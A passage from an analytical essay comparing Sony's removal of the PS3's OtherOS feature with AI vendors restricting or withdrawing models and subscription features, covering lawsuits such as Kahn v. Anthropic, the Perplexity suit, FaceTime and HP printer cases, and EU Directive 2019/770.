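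A restriction on a hosted model should be harder to evade than Update 3.21. Hackers could refuse Sony's update and keep their machines as they were, but the vendor of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so people misusing it have no old version to keep. The vendor can also start with a milder measure, such as blocking one kind of request or closing abusers' accounts, and see fairly quickly whether that is enough.

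A person who loses access to a hosted model may be able to switch to an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw. Sony had a similar problem because old firmware and published keys stayed in circulation whatever it did afterwards.

How much a removal helps depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and open-weight models match it in late July. If the company removes the ability at the start of February, most attackers go without it for nearly six months, and software makers can use that time to repair some of the weaknesses the model would have found. If the company waits until September, attackers can switch to an open-weight model the same day. Honest customers can switch too, which reduces their loss, but the company can no longer see what people who switch are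 doing or stop attackers by closing their accounts. A late restriction could therefore leave the public slightly worse off.

The real gap could be much longer or shorter than in this example. Large open-weight models also need expensive computers and some skill to run, so a restriction may still stop casual misuse after it no longer stops a well-funded group. A company that restricts a model for safety could check every few months whether an equally capable open-weight model has appeared, and restore the capability if the restriction no longer protects anyone. Sony had a comparable chance after December 2010, because its signing keys were compromised and pirates no longer needed Linux, but it did not bring OtherOS back.

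## What an AI customer has bought

AI companies have a good argument that the OtherOS case has little to do with them. Sony sold people a machine and later changed it, but a company that sells access to a hosted model never hands the model over, so restricting it later doesn't take away anything its customers own.

A hosted model also costs money every day, because the vendor has to keep it loaded on expensive chips however few people use it. Suppose an old model needs $150,000 of computing a month and 2,000 people still pay $20 a month each for it. The vendor takes in $40,000 a month and loses $110,000.

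AI vendors usually sell access by the month. If a vendor drops a feature on the last day of a customer's month, the customer has already received everything that month's payment covered and can spend the next $20 elsewhere. A PS3 owner had paid several hundred dollars upfront and could not get that money back by switching to another product.

The argument is a good one for a hosted model sold by the month, but companies also deliver AI in ways that lack one or more of these features:

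| Form of delivery | What the vendor typically promises | What the vendor can withdraw | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI built into a device | The functions it advertised with the hardware | Anything that depends on updates or its servers | The hardware, and whatever runs without the vendor |
| Fixed-term subscription | A described service for a set period | The whole service | Saved work, and perhaps a claim for the unused months |
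| Monthly subscription | A described service until the next payment | The whole service | Saved work, and the money for later months |
| Programming interface | A named model at a price per use | The model, or the customer's access to it | The customer's own software, data and saved answers |
| Downloaded open weights | A file and a licence to use it | Later versions and support | A working copy |

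### AI built into a device

Among these forms, a device with AI inside is closest to the PS3. On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" from three models of its Echo speaker. An Echo normally sends a recording of each request to Amazon, whose computers work out what the person said. With the setting on, the speaker turned the speech into text itself and sent Amazon only the text. The setting was available to American customers who spoke to the device in English. Amazon told those who used it that it was adding generative AI features that relied on processing in its cloud. They could still have Amazon delete the recordings afterwards, but they could no longer avoid sending them.

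Echo owners had less choice than PS3 owners in one way. A PS3 owner who refused Update 3.21 still had a console that ran Linux and played older games, while an Echo is not much use to someone who will not let it send recordings. But the Echo owners' loss was narrower, because the speaker answered the same questions as before. The change mainly affected people who had chosen one of those three models for its privacy.

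None of the three points in the AI companies' argument helps Amazon much here. Amazon had handed over the speaker, the speaker's own chip did the transcription, and the customer had paid for the hardware in full. Amazon had to maintain a second way of handling requests, much as Sony had to keep OtherOS working with new firmware. But Amazon was making room for new features, whereas Tesla recalled its rolling stop to remove a danger.

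Some devices do very little on their own. Humane sold its AI Pin, an assistant worn on clothing, for $699 plus a monthly fee. In February 2025 the company agreed to sell most of its business to HP and gave owners ten days' notice that it would switch off the servers. After that the pin could not make calls or answer questions, though it could still report its battery level. Humane offered refunds only to buyers still within the 90-day return period. These customers owned their pins as fully as anyone owned a PS3, but nearly everything they had paid for was a hosted service. A shopper could not easily have told from the box which functions ran on the device.

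### Monthly subscriptions and *Kahn v. Anthropic*

In the first major ruling on what an AI subscription promises, a judge counted monthly billing in the customers' favour, even though the AI companies' argument should be strongest for monthly subscriptions.

Karl Kahn, a Claude subscriber, sued Anthropic in June 2026 in the federal court where PlayStation 3 owners had sued Sony. A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, later joined the case. They want to represent everyone who bought the Claude Max subscription, which Anthropic advertised as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan, depending on the price.

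Those multiples applied to each five-hour session. Anthropic also set a weekly limit, which was higher for Max than for Pro but not five or twenty times higher. In his *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse cited the plaintiffs' calculations for one model, Claude Sonnet 4. The last two rows here follow from their figures and the monthly prices:

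| | Pro | Max 5x | Max 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| Advertised usage, with Pro as 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Alleged weekly usage, with Pro as 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Price of one Pro plan's worth of usage, as advertised | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| The same, on the alleged weekly figures | $20 | $28.57 | $33.33 |

If the plaintiffs are right, someone who moved to the $200 plan expecting to pay half as much per unit of use paid two-thirds more instead. The plan was still useful to someone who needed to do a lot of work in one afternoon, because it did raise the session limit.

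A customer on the more expensive plan could run out first because a full session on Max 20x uses 20 times as much as one on Pro, but the weekly allowance is only six times as large. The Max 20x customer therefore gets 30% as many full sessions a week as a Pro customer. Kahn said that one full session used 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance lasts for fewer than seven full sessions, or about 33 hours.

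One customer quoted in the order had used half of the week's allowance on Max 20x by the third day, and complained that the Max 5x allowance had lasted until Saturday under equally heavy use. By the plaintiffs' own figures, the allowance on the more expensive plan should have lasted longer for the same work. The customer was probably doing more work without noticing, perhaps because the session limit no longer interrupted them.

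Anthropic answered that the plans clearly referred to usage per session and that any other reading required "impermissible leaps", according to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026). It also said it had "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. On the sales page, an asterisk after "more usage" led to a note that limits applied. But the note did not say the multiples were per session, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). That explanation was on a help page, which Tse wrote was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages".

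Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading". He reasoned that because customers pay by the month, they could sensibly expect five or twenty times more usage per month. The OtherOS owners had lost their warranty claims largely because Sony never said how long Linux and PSN would work together. Unlike the sale of a console, a subscription covers a set period. The period may be short, but the customer can compare what the vendor advertised with what it delivered during that time.

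Anthropic also argued that a Claude subscription was neither a good nor a service under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, one of the three California statutes that the OtherOS owners had used. The Act defines goods as "tangible chattels", meaning physical objects, and services as work or labour for non-business use. Tse rejected the argument, which would have denied the Act's protection to people who subscribe to hosted models.

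He did accept that the Act protects only people who buy for personal use. Kahn had not given enough detail about how he used Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*, he had started with casual use and then taken up heavy programming. Smith's claim under the same Act survived. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*, summarised an account by Courthouse News of how the other claims fared:

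| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for Smith | Goes ahead |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for Kahn | Dismissed for lack of detail about personal use |
| Negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement | Goes ahead |
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead |
| Unfair Competition Law | Dismissed |
| False Advertising Law | Dismissed |
| Unfairly tightening limits during a billing period | Dismissed |

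The pattern differs from the Sony case, in which the owners dropped their contract claim and the appeal judges later revived claims under all three statutes. Tse gave the plaintiffs until 2 December to amend the claims he had dismissed. If they chose not to, Anthropic had to answer the existing complaint by 16 December.

Tse has not found that Anthropic misled anyone. He could have dismissed the advertising claim at this stage only if the advertisement itself made deception impossible to prove. A jury might still decide that people who spend $200 a month on software read the help page before buying, and so were not misled.

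*Kahn* is also mainly about what Anthropic said when it sold the plan, rather than something it took away later. The plaintiffs objected to Anthropic tightening limits partway through a month, which is closer to what Sony did, but that was one of the claims that failed. A customer who can point to a specific advertisement currently seems to have a stronger case than one who can show only that the service got worse.

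Some early subscribers are in a position closer to that of the PS3 owners. Anthropic announced the Max plans in April 2025, according to *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), and introduced weekly limits that August, as Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms* reports. Anyone who subscribed in May bought the multiples before the weekly limits existed. Kahn alleges that Anthropic sent emails in July stating how much weekly use each plan would give. If so, those customers had notice and could cancel before their next payment, which PS3 owners could not do. Kahn himself moved to the $200 plan long after the limits began.

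Another customer, Isabelo Pascual, has sued Anthropic over a decline in the service itself. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), Pascual complains of a change on 26 March that made session limits run out faster at busy hours. Pascual also cites technical faults that weakened the reasoning of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April. Anthropic acknowledged the faults, reset customers' limits and raised them on 6 May. Someone on the $200 plan would have paid about $270 for the six weeks between the March change and 6 May. Being able to cancel each month limits such a loss only if the customer notices that the service has got worse. PS3 owners knew on 1 April that Linux had gone, but a subscriber who gets a poor answer may think they asked the question badly.

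Around the start of November, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with Ultra. The price is still $200, but Anthropic now advertises ten times Pro's weekly capacity. It says the $100 plan has five times Pro's capacity, both per session and per week. This simple change in wording removes the ambiguity at issue in the lawsuit.

### Paying for a year in advance

A customer who pays for a year in advance gives up the protection of being able to leave. Perplexity, an AI search company, charges $20 a month for its Pro plan or $204 for a year, so a customer saves $36 by paying annually. In return, the vendor gets the money early and keeps the customer for the year, so it arguably should not also be free to deliver much less than it described.

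Two Perplexity users say this happened to them. They filed a proposed class action on 17 June 2026, also in the federal court for northern California. They allege that Perplexity quietly cut Pro subscribers' access to Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report, and sent some questions to less capable models without properly telling anyone (Daily Journal, *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits*, 2026). According to Konnath's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* (2026), their central complaint is that Perplexity draws people into fixed terms and then "dramatically" reduces the service midway.

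Customers had been complaining for months. In February, Yadullah (2026) wrote in *If you bought an annual Perplexity subscription you were lied to* that Perplexity had cut Pro's limits and changed the models behind it since November, without emailing people who had paid $200 up front. This is one angry subscriber's account, but it shows that the complaint was older than the lawsuit. Perplexity also dropped the free credits that let Pro subscribers connect their own programs to its search service. The credits were worth only about $5, but Goosed objected in *Perplexity Pro Quietly Removes Free API Credits* that people had chosen the plan, and built things, because of them.

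On 19 May, a month before the suit, Perplexity told Android Authority that some users had different limits because their accounts came from promotional codes, and that it had tightened enforcement after fraud and unauthorised resale of those codes. It promised to make the limits clearer and to help anyone affected by mistake (Android Authority, *Perplexity Pro users claim usage limits have been drastically cut*, 2026). *Nach Gratisjahr über PayPal* (Nicolas, 2026) reported the same explanation to German readers, many of whom had received a free year of Pro through PayPal.

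Perplexity has a reasonable case against people who used stolen or resold codes, and someone with a free year has not lost any money. But its statement does not address complaints from customers who paid full price directly, or explain the cuts Yadullah described months earlier. It also predates the lawsuit, so it is not the company's legal defence. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, and the allegations remain unproven.

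The claim about weaker models would be the most serious if the plaintiffs could prove it. Sony announced what it was removing and listed the consequences, which helped its defence. A company that kept a feature's name but switched it to a cheaper model without telling customers would give them no chance to object or leave.

### A customer who loses a main feature after four months

Suppose a customer pays $240 for a year of an AI research service, mainly for a feature that writes long reports. After four months the vendor removes the feature and offers no refund. Under the Ninth Circuit's unfairness test from the Sony case, the removal is unfair if the injury is substantial, the customer could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

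The customer has eight months left, worth $160 at $20 a month. The rest of the service still works, so the loss is probably smaller. If the report feature accounted for half of the service's value to the customer, the loss is $80. The appeal judges in the Sony case instead measured how much extra a buyer had paid at the start. A customer who paid $240, but would have paid only $170 for a service that might lose its main feature, overpaid by $70. Either sum is small for one person, but the test comes from federal consumer law, under which a small harm to many people can count as substantial. An $80 loss for each of 50,000 customers adds up to $4 million.

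If the vendor had warned that it might drop the feature within the year, it could fairly argue that the customer could have avoided the injury by paying monthly. Without a warning, the customer had no particular reason to expect the removal. Cancelling in the fifth month would not bring back the $160, so the customer, like the PS3 owners, would lose something whether they cancelled or stayed. If the vendor promptly offered to refund the remaining $160, the customer could avoid most of the injury by accepting.

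The benefits of removing a feature depend on why the vendor removed it. If the vendor wanted to save money, it might show that other customers got faster service or lower prices. But it could have stopped selling the feature to new customers and let existing fixed-term subscriptions run out, which would have taken at most a year. Ending the feature this way would have been harder for Sony because its promise had no clear end date.

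If people were using the feature to break into computer systems, the vendor could not wait eight months, and the benefit of removing it at once might far outweigh $80 a customer. The strength of a customer's complaint would then depend largely on whether it was about losing the feature or not getting a refund. The vendor could easily defend removing a dangerous feature but would find it harder to defend keeping the money, because a refund would not have made anybody less safe.

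The customer has a strong argument if the vendor was saving money and a weaker one if it was removing a real danger, unless the complaint is about the missing refund. Winning in court would be harder than this suggests, since Tse rejected the claim about tightened limits. However, the *Kahn* plaintiffs were complaining about billing periods, and a customer with eight months left has more at stake than one with two weeks.

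In 2020, after the Sony appeal, the Ninth Circuit also held in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* that a federal court cannot order restitution under the Unfair Competition Law if ordinary damages would be adequate. A customer who can sue for breach of contract might therefore lose the unfairness claim in federal court before a judge applies the unfairness test, and would do better to bring it in state court.

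The customer may not reach any court. Perplexity's terms, for example, require binding arbitration "on an individual basis" for most disputes, according to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity Terms of Service*, and few people would go through arbitration alone for $80. Perplexity also caps damages at the greater of $100 or the customer's payments over the previous six months, according to ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Terms of Service*, but the cap would matter less here because it is more than this customer lost.

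### Models reached through a programming interface

Businesses often use a model through a programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send it requests. They pay for each use, so when the vendor retires the model (stops running it for customers), they have usually prepaid little or nothing and are owed little or no refund.

When a vendor retires a model, customers mainly lose the work they built around it. Suppose a small firm spends $300 a month on a model that sorts insurance claims, after paying $40,000 to write the instructions, connect the software and check thousands of results. A newer model may be better overall but handle some claims differently, so the firm has to repeat much of the checking. If that costs $15,000, the firm loses as much as it pays the vendor in more than four years. Laboratories that used PS3s had a similar problem with programs written for the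 Cell processor, but they could keep their old machines running while they moved to another system. The firm can't do this because its software stops working on the day the vendor retires the model.

Consumer law will rarely help, because the firm did not buy for personal use. Even Kahn, an individual with an ordinary subscription, had trouble meeting this requirement. An API customer depends mainly on its contract and the vendor's deprecation notice. Six months' notice might help this firm more than a refund, because the firm could test the replacement while the old model still worked.

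The model name a customer chose also affects which changes they can reasonably complain about. Vendors commonly offer a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same, and a general name that moves to newer versions as they appear. A customer who chose the general name accepted changes in return for improvements. One who chose the dated version has good reason to complain if its behaviour changes before retirement, but less reason to complain about the retirement itself, because a dated version is plainly one of a series.

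The argument from cost is more persuasive here than for a prepaid subscription. If the firm wants the old model, it can offer to pay more for it, and if the offer covers the vendor's costs, the vendor can no longer cite them as its reason for refusing. The vendor might still refuse because the model is dangerous or because it needs the chips for something else.

### Open weights that the customer has downloaded

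A vendor cannot recall weights that a customer has downloaded. It can stop offering the download, end support or publish the next version on stricter terms, but the existing copy will keep working. The customer is better protected than PS3 owners were, because new PS3 games needed new firmware, while a downloaded model can answer new questions without an update.

The vendor's legal rights vary more than its technical control. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many developers use for open models, grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model. To enforce this, Meta would have to find the user and probably go to court. Sony's position with the PS3 was nearly the opposite, because it could easily disable OtherOS through an update, but its legal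 right to do so was in doubt.

In exchange for this security, customers must pay to run the model themselves, and nobody has to fix its faults. Many people therefore use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which can withdraw it as easily as any other hosted model. But another company can offer the same weights, so the customer may only need to switch suppliers and change a few lines of software. The insurance firm could then avoid most of the $15,000 in new checks.

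## Whether a clause in the terms is enough

Sony warned in its terms that updates might cause "some loss of functionality", but no American court decided whether the warning justified removing OtherOS. Owners of phones, computers and printers have since sued over other updates, and the results have depended on the vendor's reason for the update at least as much as on its terms. European law is more explicit and lets a vendor make a digital service worse only if a clause in its terms gives a valid reason for doing so.

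### FaceTime on older iPhones

Apple advertised the iPhone 4, released in 2010, as the first iPhone with FaceTime, its video-calling feature. About 90% to 95% of calls went directly between phones. The rest passed through relay servers that Apple paid Akamai to run. In November 2012 a jury found that the direct method infringed another firm's patents, so Apple sent every call through the servers. According to iPhone owners who later sued, this raised Apple's fees by $3.2 million a month.

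Apple's next operating system, iOS 7, used a new direct method, so Apple saved money whenever somebody installed it. Many iPhone 4 owners kept the old software because, they said, iOS 7 made the phone slow and likely to crash, and Apple did not let users go back after installing it. On 16 April 2014 FaceTime stopped working on phones with the old software. The owners alleged that Apple had deliberately made a digital certificate expire early and then blamed a bug. They could give up FaceTime, install iOS 7 and put up with a worse phone, or buy a new one.

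In *Grace v. Apple, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2017), Apple relied on a licence term reserving the right to "change, suspend, remove, or disable access to any Services at any time without notice". Judge Lucy Koh found that this did not cover FaceTime, because Apple had defined "Services" as things like the App Store, iCloud and Maps, and had called FaceTime a "feature" of the phone's software. Apple had also disclaimed any promise that its software would be "uninterrupted or error-free", but Koh thought this covered a dropped call or a temporary fault, not a permanent loss. She distinguished an earlier case about the month-long PlayStation Network outage, in which another court had relied on similar wording in Sony's favour.

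The ruling gives customers only limited protection, since a vendor can redefine "Services" to include every feature. Koh did not have to decide whether a wider clause would have defeated the iPhone owners' two claims, which were trespass to chattels (interference that makes someone's property less useful or valuable) and unfair business practice. Trespass to chattels is closely related to conversion, the claim that the OtherOS owners' lawyers left out of their opening brief. On the unfair-practice claim, Apple argued that its relay costs outweighed the harm to owners, and Koh replied that a court could not weigh the two without evidence. She also rejected the argument that FaceTime was free, because owners had paid for it in the price of the phone.

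Apple settled for $18 million in the month the trial was due to begin, and each owner's share would be about $3, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple to pay $18M to settle class action lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $18 Million FaceTime Settlement Gets Consumers' OK* (2021) reported that the settlement covered 3.2 million people, nearly all of whom would be paid without filing a claim. More than $6 million went on lawyers' fees and expenses, according to Law Street Media's *Court Gives Final Approval to $18M Class Action Settlement Regarding Disabled FaceTime*. Apple paid about $5.60 per person covered, while Sony paid 37.5 cents per console. Sony's claimants each received more than Apple's only because so few people claimed.

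### Security updates that slow a device

In January 2018 *The New York Times* learned of two security flaws in processors that Apple and many other companies used. The fixes slowed some devices, and customers sued Apple and Intel. The customers lost both cases on appeal in 2023, and the judges did not rely on a clause about future changes in either case.

In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Apple Processor Litigation* (2023), the owners argued that Apple kept praising the security and speed of its devices after learning of the flaws. But Apple made the statements about security in May 2017, and the owners had not shown that it knew of the flaws before June. The judges dismissed some of Apple's statements about speed as ordinary boasting. The owners also argued that Apple should have disclosed the flaws, but they had not alleged that they would have seen a disclosure.

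The ruling on timing could make a case like the OtherOS owners' harder to win. In 2014 the same court allowed deception claims against Sony because Sony later made owners choose between two advertised features. In 2023 it asked whether Apple's statements were misleading when Apple made them. A customer suing under the 2023 approach would do better to argue that the vendor already knew it might remove the feature and didn't say so.

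Judge Richard Paez dissented on one point. He thought a jury should decide whether Apple's claim about the speed of a new iPhone would mislead a reasonable customer. In September 2017 Apple had advertised the phone as 70% faster than the previous model. The owners alleged that the security updates slowed all the devices by up to 40%. Suppose the old phone scored 100 on a speed test and the new one 170. After a 40% cut they would score 60 and 102. The new phone would still be 70% faster than the old one, as advertised, but only slightly faster than the old one was before the update.

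Paez's point applies to AI plans sold as a multiple of a cheaper plan. A vendor that advertises "five times the usage" can halve the allowances on both plans without making the claim false.

Koh had become an appeal judge by the time of the Intel case, *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). She and two colleagues applied the balancing test she had used for FaceTime, but this time they dismissed the unfairness claim without waiting for evidence, because the customers had not plausibly alleged that the loss of speed outweighed the value of even partial protection from attack.

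Apple disabled FaceTime, allegedly to save money, while Intel's patches protected the people who installed them. That difference probably mattered more than anything in either company's terms. Sony's update falls in between, since it responded to a real security problem but mainly protected Sony and the game publishers. An AI company that makes a model slower by adding a check for dangerous requests would be closer to Intel, though the people it protects may not be its customers. The two 2023 decisions, like the Sony ruling, are not binding precedent.

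### HP's printer updates

HP has repeatedly issued firmware that stops its printers from accepting ink or toner cartridges with other companies' chips. It calls the system Dynamic Security. Customers say the purpose is to sell more of HP's own cartridges, and they have sued over it several times with mixed results.

The first of these cases went fairly well for the printer owners. In *San Miguel et al v. HP Inc* (2018), Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California dismissed some of the claims and allowed others, and HP then agreed not to restore the block on the printers involved. John Parziale brought a similar suit in the same court after an update stopped his cartridges from working. His anti-hacking and trespass claims survived HP's first motion to dismiss. After he rewrote his complaint, HP argued that his new allegations undermined those claims, and Davila dismissed the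 whole complaint in *Parziale v. HP, Inc* (2020).

A third group sued in December 2020. The court let most of their complaint proceed in October 2021, but in 2023 it refused to let customers seek damages as a group. They could still seek an order changing what HP did. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), HP admitted no wrongdoing. It promised to keep warning owners of the listed printers that its updates would "block cartridges that previously worked", and to let them decline those updates. For most of the models, these promises last only a year. HP agreed to pay each of the three named plaintiffs $5,000 and their lawyers $725,000, according to TechSpot. Other customers received no money but kept the right to sue for it themselves.

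HP's warning is much better than Sony's because an owner can tell from it which function will stop working and why. But HP can keep blocking cartridges as long as it gives the warning. A vendor that expects a similar outcome has good reason to write clearer terms but much less reason to avoid restricting the feature.

### How Europeans challenged the removal of OtherOS

Soon after Amazon gave a British owner a partial refund, Sony announced that it would not pay refunds or compensate shops that did. In MCV's *Sony rules out OtherOS refunds*, Sony spokesman David Wilson said that neither the box nor the manual mentioned Linux, that the box warned that the design could change without notice, and that the licence allowed Sony to update the software. His point about the manual is narrow, since the American manual, at least, described OtherOS without naming Linux.

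Sony was right that the British law on the sale of goods bound the shop and not the manufacturer. In Out-Law's *Sony's firmware update shows how retailers can be exposed*, Richard Parkinson, a technology lawyer, thought the law favoured owners if Sony had promoted the feature. He doubted that shops could recover the cost, because their contracts with suppliers often excluded such claims and few shops would want to fight Sony. Parkinson also pointed to British rules from 1999 on unfair contract terms, which listed a term letting a seller alter a product "without a valid reason" as one that might be unfair. If a court found Sony's clause unfair, the clause would be void.

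In January 2011 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded body, complained to the country's Consumer Ombudsman. In *PlayStation 3 violates the Norwegian Marketing Control Act* (2011), it objected that Sony claimed "a universal right to change or remove functionality". The following month, in *Consumer vs. gamer* (2011), it added that owners accepted the PSN terms when they signed up for an account, which they could do only after buying the console. Sony was therefore relying on a contract that the customer had not seen when deciding whether to pay.

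The Council accepted that companies need some freedom to change their products, but it could find no limit on that freedom in Sony's terms. As worded, they allowed Sony to cut off online play for one age group or one country. The Council wanted buyers to keep the advertised functions for the product's expected life.

In one comparison, the terms for three consoles and the online game shop Steam ran from about 7,900 to 13,000 words, including privacy statements. Sony's lawyers stressed how short its licence was, but an owner who also used the PlayStation Network had to accept far more text. Mark Ashelford, a London lawyer interviewed by The Escapist, said that courts had already criticised companies for making customers declare that they had read terms they plainly had not read.

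In April 2011, Finland's consumer complaints board recommended that Sony and the shop together pay a PlayStation 3 owner €100 for the removal of OtherOS, according to Techdirt's *Sony Told To Pay Finnish Man 100 Euros For Removing OtherOS* (2011). That was more than ten times what American claimants later received. Sony had relied on its licence, but the board said a licence could not override consumer law, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Sony Should Pay For OtherOS Removal, Says Finnish Board* (2011). The board, now called the Consumer Disputes Board, cannot force anyone to pay, though it says most businesses follow its recommendations.

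A clause can also expose the vendor to penalties. In a later case about digital games, Australia's Federal Court found that Sony's European subsidiary had misled customers through its terms of service. As Sony had to explain in a *Corrective Notice*, one clause implied that buyers had no guarantee of a game's quality or functionality. The court found the clause misleading even though Sony had added that it did not exclude liability under "applicable law". The court ordered the company to pay 3.5 million Australian dollars for this and other misleading statements, according to Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC.

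### What a European vendor must do before changing a service

Since 2022 European customers have had more specific protection. Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services that a business supplies to consumers over a period of time. A vendor does not need the article for changes that merely keep a service working as promised, such as most security fixes. For anything beyond that, it must meet these conditions:

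- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The customer must not pay extra.
- The vendor must explain the change clearly.
- If the change does more than minor harm, the vendor must also give reasonable notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The customer then has 30 days to leave without charge.

That last right to leave doesn't apply if the vendor lets customers keep the unchanged service at no extra cost. Otherwise, a customer who has paid ahead can leave and get a refund for the unused period. The customer with the $240 annual subscription in the earlier example could get back the remaining $160 without proving that anyone had misled them.

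The directive's introductory notes give examples of valid reasons, including a new technical environment, a rise in the number of users and other important operational needs. A serious security risk would surely qualify. Saving money is a harder case, because a court that read "operational needs" broadly could accept almost any cut to a service.

German courts have been strict about such clauses. The Munich appeal court (OLG München, 2024) struck down a clause that let an online sports-video service change the content and quality of its packages without giving a reason. It also held that a clause must satisfy both the general German law on unfair terms and the national version of Article 19.

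The Berlin Court of Appeal ruled against Sony in a case about PlayStation Plus, its paid subscription for online play and games. Stephan Steininger, of the trade magazine GamesMarket, reported that Sony had claimed the right to change the games and online features at any time without notice. The court also rejected a clause on price rises, even though Sony had promised 60 days' notice, time to cancel and a list of reasons such as inflation and exchange rates. It reasoned that Sony did not need this clause because it could end the contract at short notice and offer a new one. The clause's wording is in the *Anlage zur Klage gegen Sony Interactive Entertainment Network Europe Limited* (2023), which lists the clauses that the German consumer federation challenged. When Steininger wrote, the ruling was not yet final because Sony had asked Germany's highest civil court to hear the case.

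### Consoles, phones and cars

Software built into a product usually falls under a different law, Directive 2019/771 on the sale of goods. That directive applies if the sales contract includes the software or online service, or if it is unclear whether it does. A car's built-in driver assistance would fall under it, while a navigation service that the owner subscribes to separately a year later would probably fall under Article 19. OtherOS came with the console, but PSN is less clear, because owners signed up for it separately and Sony advertised it as part of what the PS3 could do.

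The sales directive has no equivalent of Article 19, so someone who rents a service by the month oddly has a clearer rule about changes than someone who has bought a machine.

Buyers of goods have other protection. The seller must provide the updates that the product needs, including security updates, for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. The manufacturer's public statements help determine what the buyer can expect. A seller can offer less only if it tells the buyer specifically about the shortcoming at the time of sale and the buyer expressly and separately accepts it, so a sentence deep in a software licence would not be enough.

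The main difficulty is that the directive generally makes sellers responsible only for faults that existed on delivery and appear within two years, though countries can allow longer. A console that ran Linux on delivery had no such fault, so a buyer would have to argue that an update removing an advertised function is itself a failure to supply the product properly. That argument is reasonable, but the directive does not settle it.

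Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 deals with changes more directly. A trader may reserve the right to modify digital content, but the modified version must still match its description, be of satisfactory quality and suit any purpose the customer made known. The trader can therefore use such a clause to change how a feature works, but has much less room to remove one that was part of the description. A product also falls short of the Act's standards if the software inside it does. Even under the Act, an owner complaining about OtherOS would have needed to show that the seller had described the console as able to run Linux, so Sony's point about the box would still be relevant.

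In October 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million and Samsung €5 million over updates that had made older phones slow or unreliable. It found that both companies had pressed customers to install software their phones could not handle well, without proper warning or a good way to return to the old version. Half of Apple's fine was for telling customers too little about how batteries wear out and how to replace them. The authority used the law on unfair commercial practices, so it looked at how the companies had treated customers and did not need to find a breach of contract.

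### Update 3.21 under the European conditions

These laws came too late for the PS3, and the sales rules would have covered at least part of it. Article 19 is still a useful test of how Sony behaved, because it deals with the same problem of a vendor changing something that customers already use:

| Condition | Update 3.21 |
|---|---|
| The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason | Doubtful, because Sony's warning about lost functions did not explain when or why Sony would remove one |
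| No extra cost | Met, since the update was free |
| Clear explanation | Mostly met, since Sony listed what owners would lose |
| Reasonable notice in a form the customer can keep | Probably not met, with four days' notice on a blog |
| A right to leave without charge | Not met for owners with money in their PSN accounts |
| Or the option to keep the unchanged service | Not met, because owners who kept Linux lost PSN |

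Sony could easily have met several of these conditions by emailing PSN members a month ahead and refunding their unspent money. The first would have been harder to meet in 2010, because Sony would have needed to put the reason in the contract before anyone bought a console. For example, it could have written that it might disable OtherOS if someone used the feature to break the console's security. Some buyers might then have paid less or bought a different machine.

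Even full compliance would not have helped most owners much. Article 19 mainly protects customers by giving them the right to leave, and an owner who left PSN lost only PSN. But owners had spent their money on the console, so a partial refund of the purchase price, like those from Amazon and the Finnish board, compensates for that loss better.

### The clauses in AI vendors' terms

The right to leave a service is more useful to an AI subscriber than to a PlayStation 3 owner, because the subscriber has no console to lose. Whether a vendor can rely on a clause in its terms depends largely on how specific the clause is.

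The large AI companies word their clauses differently. In its general terms of May 2024, Google told customers that it might remove features or lower limits, and promised reasonable notice of changes that hurt them, except in urgent cases such as security problems. Anthropic told customers in its consumer terms that it might remove features, reduce capacity limits or stop offering old services. OpenAI promised to give notice if it discontinued its services and to refund any that were prepaid and unused. In its terms for European customers, it also listed reasons for making changes, including legal requirements, safety and security, and the normal development of its services.

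A bare statement that features may be added or removed would be weak under Article 19 because it gives no reason. A list of reasons like OpenAI's is much better. Safety and legal requirements are specific enough for a customer to check, at least roughly, whether one applies. The normal development of a service is a much broader reason that could cover almost any change, and the Munich court's ruling suggests a German judge might be sceptical of it.

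Notice is harder to judge when a company removes a capability for safety reasons. Article 19 has no separate rule for emergencies, but it requires only "reasonable" notice, and what is reasonable presumably depends on the danger. A company could remove a dangerous capability at once, explain why by email and still let annual subscribers leave with a refund. Google's exception for urgent cases is sensible for notice, but it would not remove a customer's right to leave.

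Someone who misses a particular model has a weaker claim. When a chatbot company replaces a model with a newer one during a subscription, the directive lets a European customer end the contract only if the harm is more than minor, and under its recitals that harm should be assessed objectively. A subscriber attached to GPT-4o's way of writing might feel the loss deeply, but OpenAI could answer that the replacement does everything such a service normally does. Losing image generation or long research reports would be easier to recognise as more than minor harm.

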